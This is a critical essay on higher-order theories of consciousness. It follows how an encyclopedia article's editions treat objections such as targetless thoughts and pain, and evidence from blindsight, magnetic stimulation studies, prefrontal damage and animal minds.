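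Such anecdotes can show that people sincerely report pain when its usual cause, or their usual reaction to it, is missing. But the patients' reports are the only evidence, and they would be the same under any of these explanations, so they can't establish that a first-order pain is missing.

### Why pain matters

Block's 2011 paper also raised a difficulty that would remain even if targetless thoughts never occurred. Pain is awful, and it agitates people and makes them want it to stop. Why should the mere thought that one is in pain do any of this? It would be remarkable if it did, because thoughts don't generally have the causal powers of the things they are about.

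Rosenthal and Weisberg replied in the same journal that seeming to be in pain is enough for conscious pain. Block had accused Weisberg of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) accepted the charge, but argued that the higher-order approach explains the sense of the phrase that matters and blamed the supposed incoherence on Block's own controversial notion. Carruthers and Gennaro rightly doubt that these replies fully answer Block. Even if a higher-order thought makes it seem to someone that she is in pain, that does not explain why she grips the chair. Weisberg and Rosenthal do not address the awfulness of pain in their 2025 discussion of misrepresentation.

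If the morphine patients have only a thought of pain, their indifference is what Block would predict. But the dental patients presumably do mind their pain. If a thought alone explains their pain, that thought has the powers Block thinks it would lack.

In the 2018 edition, Carruthers added an argument that the concept *pain* is much coarser than any particular pain, so someone who merely thinks "I am experiencing pain" should lack the fine, indescribable detail of a real pain. The 2023 edition no longer has this argument. The article also leaves out the end of the exchange. According to Rosenthal's list of publications, the same issue of *Analysis* carried a further response by Block. The article's 2026 bibliography includes neither this response nor Brown's 2025 work on his own theory, which Weisberg and Rosenthal discuss. The newest works the article cites on targetless thoughts date from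 2022.

### Wrong targets and missing ones

Misrepresentation is a different problem, in which the first-order state exists but the higher-order state describes it wrongly. For example, someone might think "I am seeing red" while seeing green. If the experience is of green, the first-order state determines it. Lau and Brown point out in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations* (2019) that accepting this in a sense gives up the higher-order approach. If the experience is of red, the perception of green contributes nothing to how it feels. Rosenthal, Weisberg and Brown all hold that the experience is of red.

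Another response is that large mismatches don't happen. A large mismatch might prevent the higher-order thought from forming, so someone could mistake her experience of green for one of turquoise but not for one of red. Weisberg and Rosenthal link this idea to Gennaro but think it misses the point, because even if mismatches never occurred, one could still ask which state explains how an accurate experience feels.

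Weisberg and Rosenthal also claim to have real examples. In some experiments on unnoticed changes, people still seem to see the old feature, although there is evidence that their visual system has registered the new one. Weisberg and Rosenthal infer that the viewers are wrong about their own perceptions. But the visual system might hold two first-order states at once, a conscious one of the old feature and an unconscious one of the new. Weisberg and Rosenthal also suggest that a missing target is a special case of misrepresentation. The experiments don't support that step, because the viewers are looking at a picture and have plenty of visual states.

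Carruthers and Gennaro say that the targetless problem affects inner-sense and actualist theories but not dispositionalist or self-representational ones, because on the latter two the higher-order state can't exist without its target. This argument is incomplete for dispositionalism. On Carruthers's old dispositionalist theory, the content *seems red* does disappear if the perception of red does, but the theory doesn't rule out a stray thought, "I am seeing red", in someone who has no such perception. The dispositionalist has to say that the thought produces no experience, which is Gennaro's answer and has the same awkward result.

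Self-representational theories differ in whether they rule out a higher-order representation whose target is missing. If a single state represents itself, the target can't be missing. In a part-whole theory such as Kriegel's, the whole can't exist without the perception, but Weisberg and Rosenthal ask why the higher-order part couldn't occur alone, and they find no answer in Kriegel or Gennaro. Kriegel can refuse to call that part a conscious state when it occurs alone, but he would still have to say how things seem to the person.

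Kriegel's theory also allows misrepresentation, as Picciuto's example of green and yellow shows. Both parts of the conscious state are present in that example, so requiring both doesn't prevent the mismatch. Picciuto's quotational version rules out such a mismatch. The 2023 edition included a sentence stating this explicitly, but the 2026 edition omits it. Sam Coleman defends another quotational theory. According to Rosenthal's *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance* (2018), Coleman thinks that the misrepresentation objection fails, but that higher-order theorists can't avoid a related objection without quotation.

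### Regress, spots and rocks

The standard reply to the regress is that higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious. Mark Rowlands argued against this reply in 2001, claiming that only conscious thoughts make people aware of things. On his view, if he behaves as though his dog is ill but never consciously thinks so, he isn't aware of the illness. Earlier editions included the reply that he might look back on how he had nursed the dog and say he had been aware of the illness all along. They also included the suggestion that higher-order theorists could use "aware" in a sense that doesn't require a conscious thought. The 2026 text keeps the standard reply but omits Rowlands's regress, the argument aimed directly at it.

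The revision also removed an argument by Alvin Goldman that the 2023 edition still mentioned. Goldman argued that a person with a conscious pain knows that it is conscious, and asked how she could know this if what makes it conscious is a thought she doesn't know she has. The 2010 edition replied that people can know there is water in a glass without knowing there is H2O in it. The reply works because Rosenthal is proposing what consciousness consists in, not what the word means, and Goldman accepted that his argument needs a claim about meaning.

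Dretske's objection involves two patterns of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. A person can look carefully at both, and so consciously see the extra spot, without noticing any difference. Dretske concluded that she has a conscious experience without being aware of having it. The reply is that she may be aware of seeing *that spot* without being aware that it is what distinguishes the patterns. This answers Dretske, but it requires her to have a higher-order thought that covers one spot among many, which adds to the actualist's problem with rich scenes.

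Thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious, so why should thinking about a perception make the perception conscious? Lycan replied that a rock isn't a mental state, so it's the wrong sort of thing to be conscious. Carruthers and Gennaro concede that this may seem trite. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that a higher-order thought has the content "I am in this state", and a rock isn't a state anyone can be in. People do have liver states, though, and someone could think "I am metabolizing bilirubin". Their answer is that liver states probably can't trigger such thoughts as directly as mental states can. But they also hold that a higher-order thought can produce an experience without being triggered by its supposed target, so they would still need to say what happens if the thought about bilirubin occurs spontaneously, by some accident in the brain.

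The rock objection raises the more basic question of how a thought could give a perception any feeling. Rosenthal points to people who take courses in wine or classical music. As they learn new concepts, the wine tastes different and they begin to hear the difference between oboes and clarinets. But *oaky* and *oboe* are concepts of wine and of sound, not of experiences, so these examples support a first-order theory at least as well.

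David Chalmers and others object that we can imagine a creature with all the right higher-order states and no feelings. Higher-order theorists reply that this sets the standard for an explanation too high. They say it is enough if feelings consist in those states, even if people can imagine one without the other. The article has called this dispute "hotly contested territory" since 2001. The reply may be right, but first-order theorists use it too, so it gives no reason to prefer a higher-order theory to theirs.

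The 2010 edition ended with a version of the objection that does not depend on such a high standard, but the 2026 text omits it. Suppose Freud was roughly right, and part of the unconscious mind thinks about the person's experiences while working out how to get its messages past a censor. Those thoughts would be higher-order, but the experiences would apparently remain unconscious. Carruthers suggested that such experiences might have a feel that the person can't report, or that a theorist could also require conscious states to be reportable. He did not choose between these replies. The second would explain feeling partly by access, which brings the theory closer to the first-order theories it was meant to improve on.

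## Evidence from patients, experiments and animals

The case for higher-order theories depends on there being unconscious perceptions. To show that there are, Carruthers and Gennaro cite patients whose brain damage seems to have left them able to see things without being aware of seeing them.

### Blindsight and patient D.F.

Pöppel, Held and Frost first demonstrated blindsight, according to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* (2022). Their patients had damage to the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, and said they could see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a stimulus was, they pointed to the right place. Later patients could also guess whether a pattern of stripes was horizontal or vertical. Some patients were right more than 80% of the time, even though they believed they were guessing, according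 to the neuroscientists Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham, whom Bownds quotes in *Brain correlates of visual consciousness* (2006).

These results have mostly held up. *Lights from the Dark* (2017), a paper on blindsight, acknowledges that critics have questioned some findings but calls most of them robust. It is less clear that the patients experience nothing. A patient might see a stimulus very faintly, deny seeing it because the experience is so unlike ordinary sight, and still point in the right direction. One suggestion was that small surviving parts of the primary visual cortex produce just enough activity for this. According to *Have I Been Touched?* (2024), a review of research on awareness of touch, researchers discarded that idea because blindsight also occurs in people who have lost the cortex of a whole hemisphere. But this rules out only one possible source of faint vision, so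 the case for unconscious vision still depends heavily on how far to trust patients who say they saw nothing.

D.F. has damage to both temporal lobes. She sees colours and textures almost normally, so she may recognise a banana from its yellow skin, but she can't tell whether it is straight or curved, or which way it points. She does no better than chance when experimenters ask her how a slot is tilted, but almost as well as anyone else when they ask her to post a letter through it. She also can't tell apart blocks of very different sizes, yet she reaches for and grips them normally.

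David Milner and Melvyn Goodale explain this by proposing two visual systems. One, in the temporal lobes, recognises objects and produces conscious perceptions, while the other, in the parietal lobes, guides movement and produces unconscious ones. D.F. has lost much of the temporal system but kept the parietal one. Psychologists dispute how much touching each block as she picks it up helps her. Feeling one block could help her adjust her grip for the next, but it can't give her the angle of a slot that an experimenter has just turned at random.

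Carruthers and Gennaro discuss neither of these disputes. The newest work they cite on blindsight or on the two visual systems is from 2004. But they have become a little more cautious. The two-systems evidence was a "powerful case" for unconscious visual experience in the 2016 and 2020 editions, and is only "a case" in the 2026 text.

First-order theorists can also explain how these patients behave. Dretske thought that the unconscious states are too coarse to be perceptions and are more like beliefs. This is plausible for a guess between an X and an O, but not for D.F.'s grip, which suits the particular block. Ned Block and Michael Tye allow that the patients have experiences they can't access. Carruthers and Gennaro find this very hard to believe, because the patients can't be aware of such experiences. Here Carruthers and Gennaro are assuming that people are aware of their conscious states,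 which is what the two sides disagree about.

Kirk's view, that conscious perceptions are the ones available to belief and thought, fits D.F. well, since her perception of the slot guides her hand but not her judgment. It fits blindsight less well, because a guess is a kind of judgment. But the patients have to be pressed to guess, so Kirk could say that the information is not available to them in the usual way. D.F. and the blindsight patients can't use what they see in ordinary thought, and they also aren't aware of seeing it, so we can't tell from their cases which of these makes a perception unconscious.

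### Equal accuracy and different reports

Lau and Passingham tried to separate awareness from performance in healthy people. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness* (2006), they used metacontrast masking, in which a second shape appears just after the target and makes it harder to see. They found conditions in which participants identified the target equally well but differed in whether they reported seeing it. Brain scans linked reports of seeing to activity in part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the top and side of the frontal lobes.

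A higher-order theorist can say that the first-order perceptions were equally good in both conditions and that only the awareness of them differed. But people can be equally accurate without having the same perceptions. A shape might look darker in one condition, or seem to last longer, without being any easier to identify.

The match in accuracy may also have been an artefact. Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment in *Absolute and relative blindsight*, and the effect disappeared when they used a measure of performance that a preference for one answer could not distort. Carruthers and Gennaro don't mention this result.

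A 2015 study, *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, took a similar approach. Participants reported where a brief target had appeared and whether they had seen it, while researchers recorded electrical and magnetic signals from their brains. Even when participants located the target correctly without seeing it, the signals carried considerable information about where it was. When they did see it, extra information appeared in upper parietal and frontal areas from about 270 milliseconds after the target appeared. This information was about the target and not about the person's seeing it, so it suits a first-order theory on which the brain broadcasts conscious perceptions widely.

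### Magnetic stimulation

Brain scans can't show whether prefrontal activity produces awareness or merely accompanies it. In 2010 Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues, including Lau and Passingham, investigated this by disrupting the activity. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) describe the design in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. A square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds on either side of a central point, followed by a mask. Twenty participants said which shape was on which side and rated what they saw as "clear" or "unclear". They did this before and after 20 seconds of rapid magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on each side, and before and after a sham treatment.

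The experimenters kept accuracy near 75% by adjusting the contrast of the shapes, so if the stimulation had damaged vision, participants would have needed stronger contrast to reach that accuracy. Instead, they needed slightly less contrast after both the real and the sham stimulation.

What changed was how well the ratings tracked the correct answers. Researchers measure performance on the shapes with a quantity called *d*′:

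*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

A hit here means answering "diamond on the left" when it is on the left, and a false alarm means giving that answer when it is on the right. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. A related quantity, meta-*d*′, uses the ratings to estimate how much of the same information was available for judging whether an answer was right. In theory, meta-*d*′ can't exceed *d*′. Real stimulation lowered meta-*d*′ minus *d*′ by about 0.4 compared with the sham treatment.

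Bor and colleagues tried twice to reproduce this. In the first experiment, they assigned 90 people to five groups and compared prefrontal stimulation with stimulation at the top of the head, which feels more like prefrontal stimulation than a sham does. After exclusions, each of these two groups had 12 people. The difference between the groups was 0.06, in the wrong direction and far from significant. In the second experiment, they analysed 17 people. After prefrontal stimulation, three got clearly worse at judging their answers and four got clearly better. No one got worse after prefrontal stimulation but stayed the same after stimulation at the top of the head.

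Much of the later argument was about the exclusions. Bor and colleagues removed anyone with a hit or false alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, because *z* changes very quickly near the extremes. An increase from 50% to 54% raises *z* by 0.10, but an increase from 95% to 99% raises it by 0.68, so a few lucky answers can greatly alter the score. Under the same rule, Rounis and colleagues would have kept only seven of their 20 participants.

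Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) objected in *On a failed attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* that Bor and colleagues had unnecessarily excluded about 30% of their participants. They used computer simulations to argue that the exclusions did not prevent false positives. They also pointed out that before the exclusions, Bor and colleagues' results had agreed with the original study.

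Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that researchers should exclude a score that no longer measures what it should, however this affects the rate of false positives. They added that the effect in the full data came mainly from an unexpected improvement in the control group, and disappeared when they calculated meta-*d*′ in either of two other ways. Their data are therefore hard to count as a successful replication.

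However, their results don't prove that stimulation has no effect. The groups were small, and the combined evidence only just reached the usual threshold for favouring no effect. Bor and colleagues also allowed that stimulation at medically safe levels might be too weak to have an effect. Findings from other studies conflict. Bor and colleagues cite one in which prefrontal stimulation improved people's judgments of their own accuracy, while *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, a study that used brain scans to position the stimulation, supports a causal role for the lateral prefrontal cortex. Carruthers and Gennaro still present the 2010 result without mentioning the failed replication, which came out nine years before their latest revision.

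Even if the original result is right, it does not show that stimulation changed how the shapes looked. A tired driver might get worse at telling which number plates she has misread, although the plates look just as blurred as before. Confidence can also change without any change in performance. Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, found that electrical stimulation of another prefrontal area lowered people's confidence but did not affect their accuracy or speed. The participants might have seen less clearly, or they might only have become more cautious.

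Rounis and colleagues asked people to rate how clearly they saw a shape, and clarity is closer to experience than confidence is. But rating clarity involves introspection, and Carruthers and Gennaro say it is uncontroversial that sophisticated introspection needs the prefrontal cortex. Most theories would therefore predict that disrupting this area could make the ratings worse. The experiment did not separately measure the unconscious higher-order thoughts that matter to the theory.

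### Does consciousness need the prefrontal cortex?

Carruthers and Gennaro write that if higher-order thoughts occur in the prefrontal cortex, disrupting this area should weaken or abolish conscious experience without affecting performance that depends on unconscious perception. People with severe prefrontal damage should resemble blindsight patients, who respond correctly to things they deny seeing.

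Even extensive prefrontal damage, including lobotomy, generally does not eliminate conscious experience, whereas damage to particular parts of the visual cortex can cause blindness or leave someone unable to see motion. Benjamin Kozuch uses such evidence to argue against higher-order theories. Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Lau replied in 2017 to the use of "a few null findings" against prefrontal theories. Bor and colleagues cite subtle impairments in conscious detection after prefrontal and parietal damage. They also caution that the brain may reorganise after an injury and so hide what the lost tissue used to do. Such reorganisation could help explain why patients keep most of their conscious vision, but if other areas can take over the lost function, higher-order thoughts don't have to be prefrontal.

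Imaging raises a similar problem. People absorbed in a film show widespread brain activity but little in the prefrontal cortex. Much of the prefrontal activity in other experiments may come from participants having to report what they see. In one study that Bor and colleagues describe, researchers showed each eye a different image, and what participants saw alternated between the two. When researchers tracked the switches through eye movements instead of asking for reports, prefrontal activity was much lower but did not disappear. Scans can also miss weak activity.

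Carruthers and Gennaro write that there has been "major pushback" against attributing prefrontal activity to the demand for reports, but they don't describe it. They cite a paper by Matthias Michel and Jorge Morales and another by Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues. The second citation looks misplaced, since Tsuchiya and colleagues recommended experiments without reports as a way to find the "true" neural correlates of consciousness.

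Electrical stimulation inside the skull gives mixed evidence too. Carruthers and Gennaro list Omri Raccah, Block and Kieran Fox, who reviewed such studies in 2021, among the opponents of prefrontal theories, but also say that stimulating some prefrontal areas can produce hallucinations and emotions. This would show that the prefrontal cortex can affect experience, perhaps by sending signals to sensory areas, but not that experience depends on it.

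Gennaro avoids the problem by placing most higher-order thoughts elsewhere, in parietal, temporoparietal and cingulate areas, based on studies of which areas people use to think about minds. His view is consistent with the lesion evidence, but he can't claim support from Lau and Passingham or from Rounis and colleagues, as prefrontal theorists do, because those results concerned the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Bor and colleagues also stimulated the posterior parietal cortex and found no effect on people's judgments of their accuracy. This is weak evidence against Gennaro, because they analysed only ten people in that group and may not have reached the areas he has in mind.

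Researchers with rival theories have begun to agree on experiments and predictions in advance, a practice known as adversarial collaboration. Carruthers and Gennaro mention it, citing a 2019 magazine article, but report no results. The best-known collaboration published its main results in 2025. It compared global workspace theory, the view that a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with integrated information theory, the view that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another. It did not directly test a higher-order theory.

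In 2016 Carruthers presented the two experiments as support for higher-order theories without mentioning the prefrontal controversy. The article's 2020 edition added one sentence about it. The January 2026 revision has a separate section on the prefrontal cortex, which was probably new in that revision. The section has the same title as one in Gennaro's Internet Encyclopedia entry.

### Animals and infants

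If pains and perceptions need prefrontal activity to be conscious, infants and many animals may have no conscious states. Gennaro's view about location avoids this difficulty, but higher-order thought theories face another, wherever in the brain the thoughts occur. To think "I am seeing green", a creature needs some concept of seeing. Researchers have long disputed whether even chimpanzees can think about experiences as such, so it seems unlikely that most mammals can, let alone fish. But many people find it obvious that dogs can feel pain.

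Carruthers and Gennaro point out that the required thought can be unconscious, so a dog doesn't have to introspect to feel pain. This makes the requirement easier to meet, but an unconscious thought about pain still needs a concept of pain or something that serves the same function.

Gennaro has tried to show that the concepts could be simple. In 1996 he suggested that an animal might think "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are its experiences of red and green. But the animal might instead be thinking about the colours themselves. In 2004 he proposed that animals lack the concept of *experiencing* green but have a simpler concept of *seeing* green. Carruthers and Gennaro point out that a very simple concept of seeing may only be about where someone's eyes are pointing. An animal could have that concept without thinking about any mental state.

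Gennaro later cited evidence that some animals do understand minds. Rhesus monkeys competing with others seem to take account of what their rivals can see and hear. Scrub jays that have hidden food while another animal watched return alone and hide it somewhere else. Such behaviour would be useful to a creature that knows what others have seen, but the monkeys might only be following lines of sight, and the jays might have learned that food tends to vanish when another animal was nearby. Carruthers has argued for such first-order explanations, and he and Gennaro accept in the article that one may be available for virtually any observation of animals.

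Even if the monkeys and jays do understand seeing and can think about what others see, actualist theory also requires them to apply the concept to their own perceptions whenever those perceptions are conscious. Gennaro adds evidence that animals can think about their own minds, such as signs that some remember particular past events. This is closer to what the theory requires, though an animal might remember where it hid a worm without representing itself as remembering.

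Van Gulick replies that animals need no explicit concept of experience, because higher-order representation can be implicit in how an experience affects other states and behaviour. But this account is difficult to limit. A creature's drinking implicitly represents its thirst, so a loose enough version would imply that even very simple creatures have conscious states.

A higher-order theorist could instead accept that most animals aren't conscious. Carruthers has suggested that people believe otherwise because they imagine an animal's experience, and what they imagine is conscious. This might explain why people would believe in a bat's experiences even if it had none, but it isn't evidence that the bat has none. Carruthers and Gennaro also mention similarities between human and animal brains. These similarities support the belief that animals feel pain, and they count against the theory if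 the animals don't have higher-order thoughts.

Carruthers pointed out in 2016 that if higher-order thoughts evolve easily and are common among animals, they could just as well occur in unconscious parts of the human mind. A theorist who accepts this about animals therefore can't answer the Freudian objection by denying that unconscious systems have such thoughts. The point still appeared in the 2020 edition but is not in the 2026 text.

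The article's judgment on animals softened earlier. In 2016 Carruthers wrote that higher-order theorists had tried to avoid the objection "with doubtful success". By 2020, when Gennaro had joined him, the article had dropped that phrase and added the evidence from monkeys and jays. It had also changed its claim that the simple concept of seeing "isn't" higher-order to "isn't necessarily". The Winter 2023 and 2026 texts keep these changes. The new evidence justifies some softening, but the article still doesn't answer the first-order interpretation of that evidence.

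The discussion of the objection includes only one sentence specifically about infants, and that sentence refers readers to other work. Infants deserve more discussion, because their parents and doctors have to decide how seriously to take their pain. A higher-order thought theorist must either accept that newborns have some concept of their own states or explain why their cries are not evidence of conscious pain.
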